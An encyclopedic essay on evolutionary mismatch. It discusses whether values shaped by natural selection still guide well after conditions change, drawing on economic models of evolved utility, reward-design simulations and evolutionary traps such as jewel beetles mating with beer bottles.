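# The problem of particular life: whether inherited values still guide well when the way of life changes

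## What inherited values are and why a change of life puts them in question

The problem of particular life arises when a creature inherits its values from ancestors who lived differently. Natural selection gave animals and people their tastes, fears, attachments and moral feelings because these dispositions helped earlier generations survive and reproduce in particular surroundings and with particular habits. Surroundings and habits can change much faster than selection can change the dispositions. The creature then keeps its strong preferences, but following them may no longer do any good. The name is a convenient label, since the literature has no single term for the subject. Biologists write about evolutionary mismatch, philosophers about whether an evolutionary origin discredits moral intuitions, and economists and psychologists about how agents form and revise their preferences.

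### Values, fitness and niches

A value, as the word is used here, is a lasting disposition to prefer some outcomes or actions to others, whether or not the agent can state it. This is broader than the common meaning, a moral principle. The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the word for any systematic preference, meaning any criterion by which an agent consistently ranks some options above others. A few such criteria are absolute, such as the belief most people hold that parents must always care for their children. Most only influence the choice between acceptable options, as when a shopper prefers the more sustainable of two products. People are unaware of many of the criteria they apply.

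An inherited value is a value, or a strong tendency to acquire one, that an organism has because natural selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors. For example, a young animal may inherit a readiness to grow attached to its mother even if the attachment takes weeks of contact to form. The definition excludes dispositions that spread by chance or as side effects.

Fitness means expected reproductive success, counted in surviving descendants or copies of genes. It is easily confused with health or survival, which raise fitness only when they lead to more reproduction. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, for example, proposed that values derive from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal state within safe limits. Elżanowski (2024), in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, replies that selection sets those limits wherever they yield the most offspring, and that bodies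 depart from them when doing so improves the chance of reproducing.

An organism's niche consists of the resources, dangers and other organisms that it depends on or has to deal with. Elżanowski defines the niche as all the factors that help or hinder a species' reproduction, which links it to value. An organism's way of life is the pattern of activity by which it feeds, shelters, breeds and interacts with others within its niche. Ancestral conditions are the range of past environments in which selection favoured a given inherited value. They differ from one value to the next, since thirst, for example, is far older than any concern for reputation.

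### Campbell's vicarious selectors

Animals cannot predict how each choice of food will affect the number of descendants they leave. They act on proxies, things they value that stood in for fitness in ancestral conditions, as sweetness did for nourishment. The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave an influential account of how proxies work. He coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the study of knowledge from an evolutionary point of view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of that name.

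Principia Cybernetica, an online reference work on cybernetics and evolution, traces Campbell's framework to three ideas. The first is that trials at the lowest level are blind, meaning they are generated without knowledge of which will succeed, and the bad ones are then eliminated. The second is that an organism that retains a successful pattern can compare new trials with it and reject those that don't fit before the environment eliminates them. Campbell called such a pattern a vicarious selector because it selects in place of the environment. The third is that selectors form a nested hierarchy, since a retained selector can itself vary.

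Principia Cybernetica's *Vicarious Selectors* illustrates the idea with a crystal. A crystal template retains stable molecular arrangements that would have outlasted the others anyway, so it only speeds up the result. The template never goes out of date because the physics that makes an arrangement stable does not change, whereas the conditions that an animal's selectors anticipate can change.

### From the cell membrane to the thorn bush

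Heylighen uses Campbell's idea to explain where values come from. Living things continually rebuild their own parts, a process called autopoiesis ("self-production"), and they die if it stops. Some events therefore help them and others harm them, which is not true of a river. The membrane of even the simplest cell lets food in and keeps toxins out. A swimming bacterium also uses chemical concentrations to guide its movement, which is called chemotaxis. When food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated along its path, it keeps changing direction until it is heading the right way.

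Taste shows the mechanism clearly. Suppose bitter berries in a forest are usually poisonous. Without taste, animals that eat the berries die, and those that happen to avoid them survive to have offspring. Now suppose some animals have a tongue that reacts to bitterness and a reflex that makes them spit the berries out. They survive, and their descendants inherit the reaction. The aversion prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise remove by killing the animals that make it. The animals don't need to know anything about poison, and the aversion serves them well as long as bitterness and poison go together in that forest. If they move to a valley where bitter berries are safe and nourishing, they will still spit them out and go hungry.

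Selectors make mistakes even in the environment where they evolved, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that happens to be poisonous. Heylighen acknowledges this, but adds that natural selection weeds out organisms that make such mistakes systematically, and that evolution has added further selectors to refine the cruder ones. However, this process removes only errors that were systematic for ancestors, and it has not had time to weed out an error that became systematic last year.

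In animals that have experiences, many selectors take the form of feelings. Elżanowski describes how effects on fitness are translated into experience. Injury is felt as pain, a predator's attack as fear, lack of food as hunger, and separation from companions as distress. The pleasure of eating marks an immediate gain in fitness, and the pleasure of exploring marks an expected one. On this account, a feeling matches its cause's effect on fitness in sign and, roughly, in intensity, though Elżanowski claims only that it "at least initially corresponded". These feelings are evaluative signals, which are responses that indicate to an agent how things are going and can change what it values. Interest and boredom are also evaluative signals.

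Selectors that evolved later tend to act sooner. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the thorns in its skin avoids the bush and never feels the pain. Humans extend this foresight with concepts, reasoning and social norms, and can choose goals years away. Foresight makes behaviour very flexible, but it relies on pain to mark the imagined thorn bush as bad. A person can therefore predict exactly what a choice will bring and still misjudge it, if the feeling they judge it by is out of date. Heylighen holds that values also filter perception, so that an organism notices what bears on its fitness and ignores most of the rest. If so, an outdated value may make it miss a new danger.

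Campbell does not explain what makes one thing stand in for another. *The Organization of Knowledge*, a paper Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, raises this objection and looks for the answer in how the stand-in regulates an organism's behaviour and internal state. How bad a change of conditions is depends on which view is right. If bitterness stands for poison only because the two went together in the lives of the animal's ancestors, that connection could end without anything in the animal registering it. If the relation depends on how the response regulates the animal's body now, the animal may have some sign of the change, such as the hunger that follows each rejected berry.

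### The argument in six steps

1. An inherited value persists because acting on it raised fitness in ancestral conditions.
2. Whether acting on it raises fitness depends on the conditions and on the way of life. Spitting out bitter food pays only where bitter food tends to be harmful and there is something else to eat.
3. Selection revises inherited values only over many generations, because it works through differences in who leaves descendants.
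4. Conditions and ways of life can change within one generation.
5. After such a change, an inherited value carries no guarantee that acting on it still has the effect for which selection favoured it.
6. An agent that still needs guidance must get it from a source faster than selection.

The first step follows almost directly from the definition of an inherited value. The second is consistent with the usual understanding of adaptation, which *Variations in Variation and Selection* describes as the fit of a system to the stable aspects of its environment. Selection can fit an organism only to lasting features of its environment, and cannot prepare it for their disappearance.

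Step 5 is weaker than it may sound, because a value without a guarantee may still be a good guide. Pain from a burn protects a cook at a gas stove as it protected people at a campfire, because heat still destroys skin. Biologists speak of mismatch only when a trait that served fitness in ancestral conditions no longer does so, and whether a given value has reached that point depends on the value and its circumstances. Our ancestors had no strict guarantee either, since sweet fruit killed some of them. But selection had corrected their values many times under conditions like their own. After a large enough change in conditions, that history is no longer much evidence that a value guides well.

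The last step requires value-knowledge, meaning reliable information about what is good or bad for an agent to pursue, however the agent stores it. Learning is the obvious source, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models a poorly adapted lineage that improves faster when its members pass on what they learn. Evolved creatures can already learn, but this may not solve the problem, because an animal that learns from pleasure and pain relies on signals that selection also shaped under ancestral conditions. It may quickly find new ways to pursue its old ends without learning whether those ends are still good for it.

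### Changed surroundings and changed ways of life

The dodo lived on Mauritius without predators, and over time it lost its fear and its ability to fly. When Dutch sailors landed in the late sixteenth century and brought pigs and monkeys that ate its eggs, the bird went on living as it always had, even though its surroundings had changed.

A way of life can also change while the surroundings stay the same. Suppose a family takes up farming in a valley where its grandparents foraged. The rain, the soil and the wolves are as they were. The grandparents found new food because they were restless to see what grew beyond the next ridge, but the same restlessness at harvest time makes the farmers lose their grain. Elżanowski defines a niche as the factors that help or hinder reproduction. On this definition, a new activity changes the niche by changing which factors help, even if the landscape stays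 the same. Such a change is harder to notice than the arrival of a predator because the place still looks familiar.

Much of what has changed for humans is of this sort, and it concerns other people more than the landscape. In a paper for the journal *Zygon*, Campbell discussed aspects of human nature that are "nonoptimal for complex social interdependence". He cited the biologist Garrett Hardin and the economist Mancur Olson on situations where fully informed individuals, each doing what is best for themselves, endanger goods they share. People's disposition to look after their own interests may have changed very little, while the number of strangers it affects has grown enormously.

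Values sometimes cause the change that makes them outdated. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) argues that any successful value system alters the world and so undermines its own assumptions. Its example is American liberty, a clear enough idea in the eighteenth century that the essay says has become ambiguous and partly harmful because of its own success. Defenders of liberty would dispute that, and liberty is more a cultural ideal than an inherited value. But the same mechanism applies to inherited values. People who like sweetness plant sugar cane, and their descendants have the same liking but far more sugar than any forager encountered.

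### Valid by which standard

People who ask whether an inherited value is still valid may be asking whether it serves fitness, whether it serves the agent's welfare (how well the agent's life goes for the agent), or whether it is morally right. The guarantee in step 5 concerns only fitness.

One example is the desire for sex in a couple who use contraception. Elżanowski counts sexual pleasure among the feelings into which evolution translated the value of leaving offspring, but contraception separates that pleasure from reproduction. By the standard of fitness, the desire now fails most of the times the couple act on it. It may still serve their welfare well, since they enjoy their life together and have only the children they want. Whether acting on it is morally right depends on matters such as consent and honesty, which can't be settled by counting descendants.

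A creature's welfare can differ from its fitness because a creature that feels pleasure needs no further reason to seek it. Elżanowski points to adult mammals and birds that play without any strict benefit to their fitness, and to people who pursue pleasure even at the expense of reproduction. Only creatures with experiences can have welfare. Things can be good or bad for the reproduction of an organism without experiences, but it has no welfare. Elżanowski thinks that most invertebrates have no experiences, with octopuses, crabs and their relatives as likely exceptions.

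An act can serve a person's well-being and inclusive fitness, which counts the reproduction of relatives as well as one's own, and still be immoral. An official who gives a post to an unqualified nephew may enjoy the family's gratitude and help spread their shared genes, but he wrongs the other applicants. The interests of a group can conflict with these standards too. According to Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* (1995), what is best for a human organisation continually conflicts with individual well-being and inclusive fitness. An employee's loyalty might benefit the firm but be immoral and harm the employee's own well-being and inclusive fitness.

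Extending the six steps from fitness to welfare requires an additional premise, that what raised fitness in ancestral conditions also tended to make life go well. The rough match between feeling and fitness supports this premise somewhat, though an animal could live in constant fear and still leave many offspring. A similar premise about morality is harder to defend, because selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, kind or cruel.

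Palladium instead advises people whose values no longer fit to settle on new ones, submit to "the selection process of reality" and hope that the new values prove adaptive. By itself, this advice answers only the question about fitness. To address the moral question, the essay openly takes it on faith that the process that produced human beings and their values is good. A reader who doesn't share that faith has to allow that a value could spread, last for centuries and be bad for everyone who held it.

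## Why evolution builds values that fit particular conditions

Animals and people inherit a liking for food, warmth, sex and the good opinion of others, and they learn how to get these things. In principle, an animal could instead inherit a fixed response to every situation, much as people blink when something flies at their eyes, and it would then need no values. Or it could inherit only the wish to leave as many descendants as possible, and work out everything else for itself.

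Since about 1990 a few economists have tried to explain why evolution builds values that fit particular conditions. They argue that an animal gets the information it needs to reproduce partly from inheritance and partly from its own experience. Some facts stay the same for thousands of generations, such as the fact that fatty food is rich in energy, and selection can build these into what animals like. Other facts, such as where the food is this week, change too fast for that, so each animal has to find them out for itself. On this view, inherited values fit the conditions ancestors lived in because they come only from what helped those ancestors reproduce.

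George Pugh made an early version of the argument in *The Biological Origin of Human Values* (1977). He compared the brain to a decision-making machine that attaches values to outcomes. The machine's designer has a goal, but the machine can't calculate how each action affects that goal, so it needs surrogate values that are easier to apply. In Pugh's comparison, evolution is the designer, survival is the goal, and human likes and dislikes are the surrogate values.

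### Robson's two-armed bandit

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) worked out what values add to fixed behaviour. A utility function is a precise way to write down a set of values. It assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that has one chooses the option with the highest number on average.

In Robson's model, an individual faces a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and unknown odds. The levers could stand for two patches of woodland where an animal can look for food. Each visit yields some rate of consumption, which leads to a certain rate of offspring. The animal's life is finite but long enough for many visits. Neither the animal nor its ancestors have seen these patches before, so it can't have inherited a preference for the better one. But it can inherit a utility function that scores each meal by the offspring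 such a meal tends to produce.

The animal then chooses between the two patches by a simple rule, without forming any beliefs about probabilities. The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen describes the rule's two stages in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The animal first visits the patches in turn and keeps a running total of how far one is ahead of the other in utility. When the lead exceeds a preset value, the animal settles on the leading patch. Suppose the preset value is 1, the left patch yields utilities of 2, 0 and 2, and the right patch yields 1, 1 and 0. The left patch leads by 1 after the first round, 0 after the second and 2 after the third, so the animal settles on the left patch after the third round.

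Robson proved that, in this set-up, an individual with the right utility function and a simple rule of this kind does as well as evolution could make it do, whatever the odds are. He also proved that any rule that does as well for all odds must make the individual choose as if it had that utility function. By contrast, an animal with an inherited habit of going left would do well only where left was better.

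Real animals can handle such problems. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, a survey by Robson (2001), cites a 1978 experiment in which John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Paul Taylor gave great tits a choice between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some expected reward early on to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

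Inheriting values may also take less information than inheriting fixed choices. Robson's survey compares an animal that inherits the right choice for every pair of foods with one that inherits a utility for each food. N foods form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so with 100 foods the first animal must inherit 4,950 choices and the second only 100 utilities.

The animal in Robson's model can adjust to changes in the odds of getting food, but not to changes in how much food helps it reproduce. If a food stops helping, the animal will still settle on the patch that has the most of it.

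### Why animals do not value only offspring

An animal has too few offspring to learn much from how many each choice produces. This is a reason for its utility function to include food, even though selection depends on the number of offspring. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) shows the problem with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these odds reversed. A is better, with 5/3 offspring on average against 4/3.

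An individual with no inherited preference might try each option once, then commit to the one that produced more offspring, or toss a coin if they tied. A wins with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. A third of such individuals end up permanently with the worse option. Individuals that inherit a liking for A never make this mistake, and their descendants come to dominate the population. The inherited liking reflects the experience of a great many ancestors, which is more than one individual could gather in a lifetime.

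Robson's survey compares utilities with the scores in a chess program such as Deep Blue. The program can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and adds up scores for the pieces and the position. The scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, in which case a queen's high score summarizes how much queens contributed to winning them. If someone changed the rules so that the queen moved only one square at a time, a program with the old scores would still sacrifice other pieces to save it.

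Robson and Robalino also describe a forager that chooses both what to eat and where to look for it. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could have fixed the whole routine, including where to look. They think it more likely that these chances change too fast. Selection can then build in only how the number of offspring depends on the mix of foods, and the forager has to use its knowledge of the area to choose places and divide its time among them. So whether an animal inherits a fact or has to learn it depends on how long that fact stayed true.

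### Samuelson and Swinkels on faulty information

Robson's individual learns well but has too little time to learn everything. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue instead that evolution makes animals value food and sex because they misjudge what their actions lead to. An agent that fully understood the causes and odds in its world would do best with a single desire for successful descendants, because any other desire would distort its choices.

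In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food guarded by a rival. It succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, where success means something like living long enough to reproduce. The agent doesn't know either probability. It receives an unreliable signal about each and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if one signal is much more trustworthy than the other. The single rule represents the fact that no brain comes with accurate knowledge of how reliable each kind of evidence is.

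The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and 0 from failure. It may also get a utility *y* from the act of accepting, which corresponds to the pleasure of eating. It accepts when *y* + δ is above zero, where δ is its estimate of *p* − *q*. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that fitness is highest when *y* satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are, on average, equally good for its fitness. If its estimates are already right when it judges the options equal, the best *y* is zero and it needs no appetite. If it tends to undervalue eating in those cases, pleasure compensates for the error.

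One of the paper's examples can be worked through in numbers. Suppose the chance of success from eating is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance of success from going without is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this, and its signal about going without is noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it cares only about success, it eats whenever the signal for eating is higher, so it misses many meals that would have improved its chances. The best correction is a pleasure in eating of *y* = 1/3, which raises its overall chance of success from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew the true odds would reach about 55.6 per cent, so the pleasure makes up a little under half of the shortfall caused by ignorance.

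Selection might instead have given animals better beliefs, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is far harder. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection can favour the degree of liking that works out best, however complicated the reason. It would take vastly longer to find a brain with built-in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body. Individuals can't learn this by trial and error either, because they get too little feedback. Nobody has enough children to learn which nutrients lead to healthy births, and a famine may come only after many generations of plenty.

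The model implies that the strength of a desire is a poor guide to how much the desired thing matters. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship itself. The strength of a desire depends instead on the part of an action's worth that the animal fails to grasp, and in particular on the mistakes it makes when it is close to undecided. On this account, the urge to blink is nearly irresistible because people hardly ever have reliable evidence that they should not blink.

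The same reasoning explains temptation. In the past, hunting conditions changed quickly and hunters could observe them, so a hunter's doubts about a trip were often right. The risk of famine stayed much the same, so confidence that food would remain plentiful was often wrong. Selection would therefore favour an animal that follows its judgement about hunting but finds it hard to refuse a steak in front of it. Similarly, people find cashews easy to leave in the pantry and hard to resist on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this inner conflict could have been useful in ancestral conditions. A desire that goes against someone's better judgement does not by itself show mismatch.

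Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities make up for errors of prediction, but object to the claim, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that the pleasure of an action is therefore unrelated to its fitness. The attribution is doubtful, since Samuelson and Swinkels write that choices with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. Korb and Brumley simulated agents with the same decision problem. Utility and fitness became positively correlated when the agents underrated an action that was good for fitness, and negatively correlated when they overrated a worse one, but both correlations were tiny, with a magnitude of about 0.01.

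Korb and Brumley also suggest that animals relied on feelings before they could predict much, so that pleasure had to track fitness from the start. In their simulations with agents that initially underrated the action, its mean evolved utility was 0.84 when utility began to evolve 150 steps before prediction did, and 0.40 when the order was reversed. This supports the idea only modestly, because the head start also gave utility more time to evolve.

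### Rayo and Robson on combining two sources of information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how much an animal should rely on inherited information and how much on its own information. They describe this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, like that between a firm's owner and its manager, with "Nature" as the principal and the individual as the agent. The metaphor stands for a long process in which lineages with more successful utility functions displaced the others.

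Fitness depends on the individual's action *x* and on a state of the world that neither Nature nor the individual sees. Nature has a signal *s* about the state, which covers whatever stayed constant over evolutionary time. The individual has a signal *t* about local conditions, such as the position and strength of the prey. Nature can't communicate *s* to the individual, but can choose a utility function that depends on *s*. The individual then picks the action with the highest expected utility, given *t*.

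Rayo and Robson reject two simple solutions as unrealistic. If individuals were born knowing *s*, they could care about offspring alone, but nobody is born knowing how a mate's immune system affects the health of their children. If the utility function could depend on every detail of *t*, individuals could be automata that did the right thing on each signal, but the list of instructions would be immense. In the remaining case, the individual doesn't know *s* and the utility function doesn't depend on *t*. The main theorem shows that individuals can still make the best possible choice, provided that a higher state makes more of each action worthwhile and a few similar conditions hold. They do so if their utility function is the number of offspring plus a term that depends on the action and on *s*. This term is the liking for food, or the fear of predators, that the individual feels in addition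 to any concern for offspring.

A simple case shows how strong the extra term should be. Let fitness be −(*x* − σ)², where σ is the true state, so that the best action is the one that matches the state. Let λ be the share of the total precision that belongs to the inherited signal, between 0 and 1. The best action given both signals is

*x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*,

and a utility function that leads the individual to it is

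*U* = fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] (*x* − *s*)².

The second part penalises the individual for straying from the choice implied by ancestral experience. The penalty is heavy when that experience was precise and disappears when it was worthless. If *s* is 10 and *t* is 5, an individual with λ = 0.8 chooses 9, and one with λ = 0.2 chooses 6.

Rayo and Robson give the example of a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. The inherited fear of large animals with fangs can be strong because people seldom have a good reason to approach one. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision depends more on what they can see.

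The formula also shows how an outdated inherited signal can reduce fitness. Suppose conditions change so that the best action is now 5, as the individual's own signal indicates, while the utility function still favours 10. An individual with λ = 0.8 chooses 9 and loses 16 units of fitness, while one with λ = 0.2 chooses 6 and loses 1. The values that were most reliable in ancestral conditions are the hardest to override with local evidence, so they can do the most damage after a change. Rayo and Robson note that the mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, and mention contraception.

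Their account of social values is only a sketch. Two individuals share surroundings and choose one after the other. The second can't see what the first knows, but can see what the first does, which is a clue to it. The best utility function for the second therefore makes it uncomfortable to act differently from the first. On this account, a concern with how one compares with others began as a way of using their information. This explains the wish to keep up with neighbours better than the wish to outrank them, and Robson's survey had already noted that nobody had a definitive explanation of the concern with status.

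Rayo and Robson cite a monkey experiment that does fit the sketch. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they readily learn to fear them after seeing another monkey's alarm. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers in the same way. In the model, more precise inherited information about a danger makes an individual respond more strongly to what others do about it.

### An illustration: the taste for sweet food

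The following numbers are invented, but they show how a taste can turn from helpful to harmful without any change in the animal. Suppose that eating *x* units of sweet food a day changes fitness by

*bx* − *x*²/2.

The first term is the benefit, *b* per unit eaten. The second is the loss from time spent, risk and illness, which grows faster than the amount eaten. Fitness is highest when *x* equals *b*.

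In ancestral conditions *b* is 4. Selection favours animals whose taste makes them eat 4 units, which gives them 16 − 8 = 8. Now suppose *b* falls to 1, perhaps because other food has become plentiful and the extra energy is worth less. The animals still want 4 units, but eating them now gives 4 − 8 = −4. The best amount is now 1 unit, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| | Eats 4 units | Eats the best amount |
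|---|---|---|
| Ancestral conditions (*b* = 4) | 8 | 8 (at 4 units) |
| Changed conditions (*b* = 1) | −4 | 0.5 (at 1 unit) |

The damage depends on the size of the change. An animal that always eats 4 units falls short of the best result by (*b* − 4)²/2. If *b* drops only to 3, the loss is 0.5 and the taste is still a good guide. The taste does more good than harm when *b* is above 2, but below that the animal would be better off eating no sweet food.

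Skill at finding food makes matters worse after the change. In ancestral conditions, a clumsy forager that finds only 1 unit gets 3.5, less than half of what a skilled one gets. When *b* is 1, the clumsy forager gets 0.5 and the skilled one gets −4. Learning to want less would help, but that is a different kind of learning, which a later section covers.

An animal that could sense *b* and adjust its appetite would avoid this problem. But if *b* was 4 for every ancestor, such an animal would have had no advantage over one with a fixed taste, and would have had to grow and maintain extra machinery. Selection favours adjustable values only where ancestors experienced the variation that those values adjust to.

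### The best reward for a limited learner

Computer simulations can test these ideas with agents that have to learn as they go. An early example is John Batali and William Grundy's *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996). Their simulated animals inherited a motivation system that rated the results of their actions, and they learned from those ratings. In some simulated worlds, these systems evolved to be accurate enough that learning raised fitness. They also tended to misrepresent the world in systematic ways, and some distortions made behaviour more adaptive.

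In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied the question in general form using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives at each step, and a programmer normally chooses the rule that sets it, called the reward function, to suit the task. Singh and colleagues treated the reward function as something an animal inherits, and looked for the one that would serve a given learner best.

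Their definition has four ingredients: a learner *A* with its own methods and limits, a set of reward functions that it could have, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a fitness function *F* that scores a whole life. Let *h* be the history of one life. The optimal reward function is

*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)],

where the average covers environments drawn from the range and the lives that *A* leads in them when it learns from *r*. Fitness itself is one of the rewards in the set. As Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the optimal reward can therefore never do worse on average than a reward for fitness. Whether any other reward does better has to come from experiment.

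Their Hungry–Thirsty experiment used a six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between environments. An agent that ate was free of hunger for one step, and each such step added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance at every step of becoming thirsty again. To do well, an agent had to go back and forth between food and water throughout its life of 75,000 steps.

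Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving the agent a fixed reward for every combination of hunger and thirst.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the best reward function scored being thirsty 0.04 lower than not being thirsty, although thirst did not itself reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst while the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents were rarely thirsty and ate too little as a result.

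The division of labour in this experiment matches the one the economists describe. Every environment had food, water and the same rule about thirst, and the best inherited reward reflected these constant features. The location of the food and water varied, and each agent learned it during its life. The dislike of thirst is useful only because thirst prevents eating. In a world where thirsty agents could eat, an agent with the same reward would keep walking to the water without benefit.

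In a companion experiment the food was in boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat the food at once before it escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made being hungry with a box half open less unpleasant than being hungry otherwise, so agents spent that time opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned where to go and what to do. Agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then. Singh and colleagues take this as a simple model of play and curiosity, which animals enjoy long before they get any benefit. The enjoyment helped here because all the agents lived in worlds where boxes eventually held food.

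The optimal reward also depends on the learner's limits. Q-learning, the method these agents used, would find the best behaviour for any reward if it had unlimited time, but a life is short. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* found that searching for better rewards might be particularly useful where environments vary, where conditions change over time and where lives are short. The finding about short lives matches Robson's point about offspring, since an animal that lived for a million years and had thousands of young could learn from them directly.

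A more recent simulation shows that the same kind of creature can inherit different values depending on how its ancestors' food was distributed. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated agents that were born and died, and tracked the rewards they inherited for eating and moving. Scarcer food, and food that moved from time to time, led to smaller rewards for movement. Too much food stopped evolution, presumably because agents could then survive and reproduce whatever rewards they had inherited. Rewards for poor foods were less stable than rewards for normal ones.

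### Vromen's objections to Robson

Vromen doubts that Robson has explained why values evolved. He objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors ever faced anything like a two-armed bandit, or ever competed with creatures whose every choice was genetically fixed. Without evidence that such rivals existed, comparing our ancestors with them does little to explain why values evolved.

Vromen also argues that Robson's simple rule is demanding, because the animal has to remember a running total, perhaps over a long time and while doing other things. He proposes an easier rule for a creature with little memory, which is to return to the same patch if the last visit was satisfying enough and otherwise switch. A creature with the right utility function and this rule might keep switching between patches forever. If so, the utility function isn't enough for success, and Robson has really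 explained the advantages of being clever. This is a difficulty for Robson, who thinks that preferences evolved before rationality.

The great tits partly answer this, since they came close to the best possible result with a bird's brain, but they do not show what the first animals with preferences could do. Samuelson and Swinkels avoid the problem, since their agents need values precisely because they reason badly. Korb and Brumley speculate that feelings came before prediction, which also fits the order of events Robson proposes.

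Vromen's objection to Robson's second proof is stronger. The proof shows that successful creatures choose as if they had a certain utility function, but an automaton with the right fixed responses could do the same. His objection to Robson's argument about storage and effort is less convincing. He asks why an animal with fixed choices would have to store them pair by pair. A ranking of all foods would indeed be shorter, but it is already very close to a utility function. He is right, though, that comparing utilities takes effort each time an animal chooses, and that Robson counts that effort only once.

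The complaint about historical evidence still has no good answer. These models show what selection would favour under stated conditions, but those conditions are plausible guesses about the past. Rayo and Robson claim no more than this for their own mechanism, and they accept that other arrangements could have worked equally well and that humans may have ended up with this one by historical accident.

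Vromen prefers a third possibility, which he takes from evolutionary psychologists and from researchers on simple rules of thumb. They hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, for example for finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats. Each responds to particular cues and makes some things easy to learn and others hard. These mechanisms mix feelings and beliefs together, so there is no fixed set of values with a general-purpose reasoner to serve it. They are quick and reliable in situations our ancestors faced repeatedly, but they can fail badly in new ones.

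If Vromen is right, the case that evolved values fit particular conditions becomes stronger, because ways of learning would fit those conditions too. In Robson's account, an animal in a new valley has outdated tastes at worst, and can still learn whatever it needs to know about the valley. In Vromen's account, the animal may also look for the wrong cues and struggle to learn the things that would help it recognize what has changed.

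## What happens to evolved preferences when surroundings change

If selection fits values to lasting features of the surroundings, an animal should keep its old preferences when those features disappear, even if the preferences start to harm it. Biologists have recorded this in many species. The harmful preference is usually for a cue, something an animal can sense that tends to go along with something it can't. A songbird looking for a nest site can't see how many chicks it will raise there, so it must judge by cues such as the size of the hole.

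### Evolutionary traps and the test for one

When people suddenly alter an environment, animals may keep responding to cues that used to lead to good outcomes, and survive or reproduce less well as a result. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) called this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap when the animal chooses a poor place to live. National Geographic (2013) showed a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. These frogs had evolved to attack glowing things long before Christmas lights existed.

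Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, draw on *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) to set out a two-part test for such traps. A researcher must show that animals prefer one option to the others available, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. Animals prefer the worse option in a severe trap, while in an equal-preference trap they only fail to avoid it.

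Both parts are necessary. Animals may do badly in a poor habitat because stronger rivals have taken the good ones, in which case their preferences are not at fault. Animals that prefer something strange may also do well with it. Red-necked grebes show both parts together. The food in commercial fish ponds attracts these water birds, but the fish are all of a similar age and too large for their chicks, so the birds fail to breed. Robertson and Blumstein report that another trap wiped out a whole population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly.

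### Jewel beetles and beer bottles

In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The two biologists were looking for insects near Dongara in Western Australia when they noticed a male gripping a "stubby", a squat, golden-brown bottle. They soon found three more stubbies, two with males on them.

The biologists then placed four stubbies on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their results. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and all stayed until the biologists removed them. One stayed even while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so beer did not attract them. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*, wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles.

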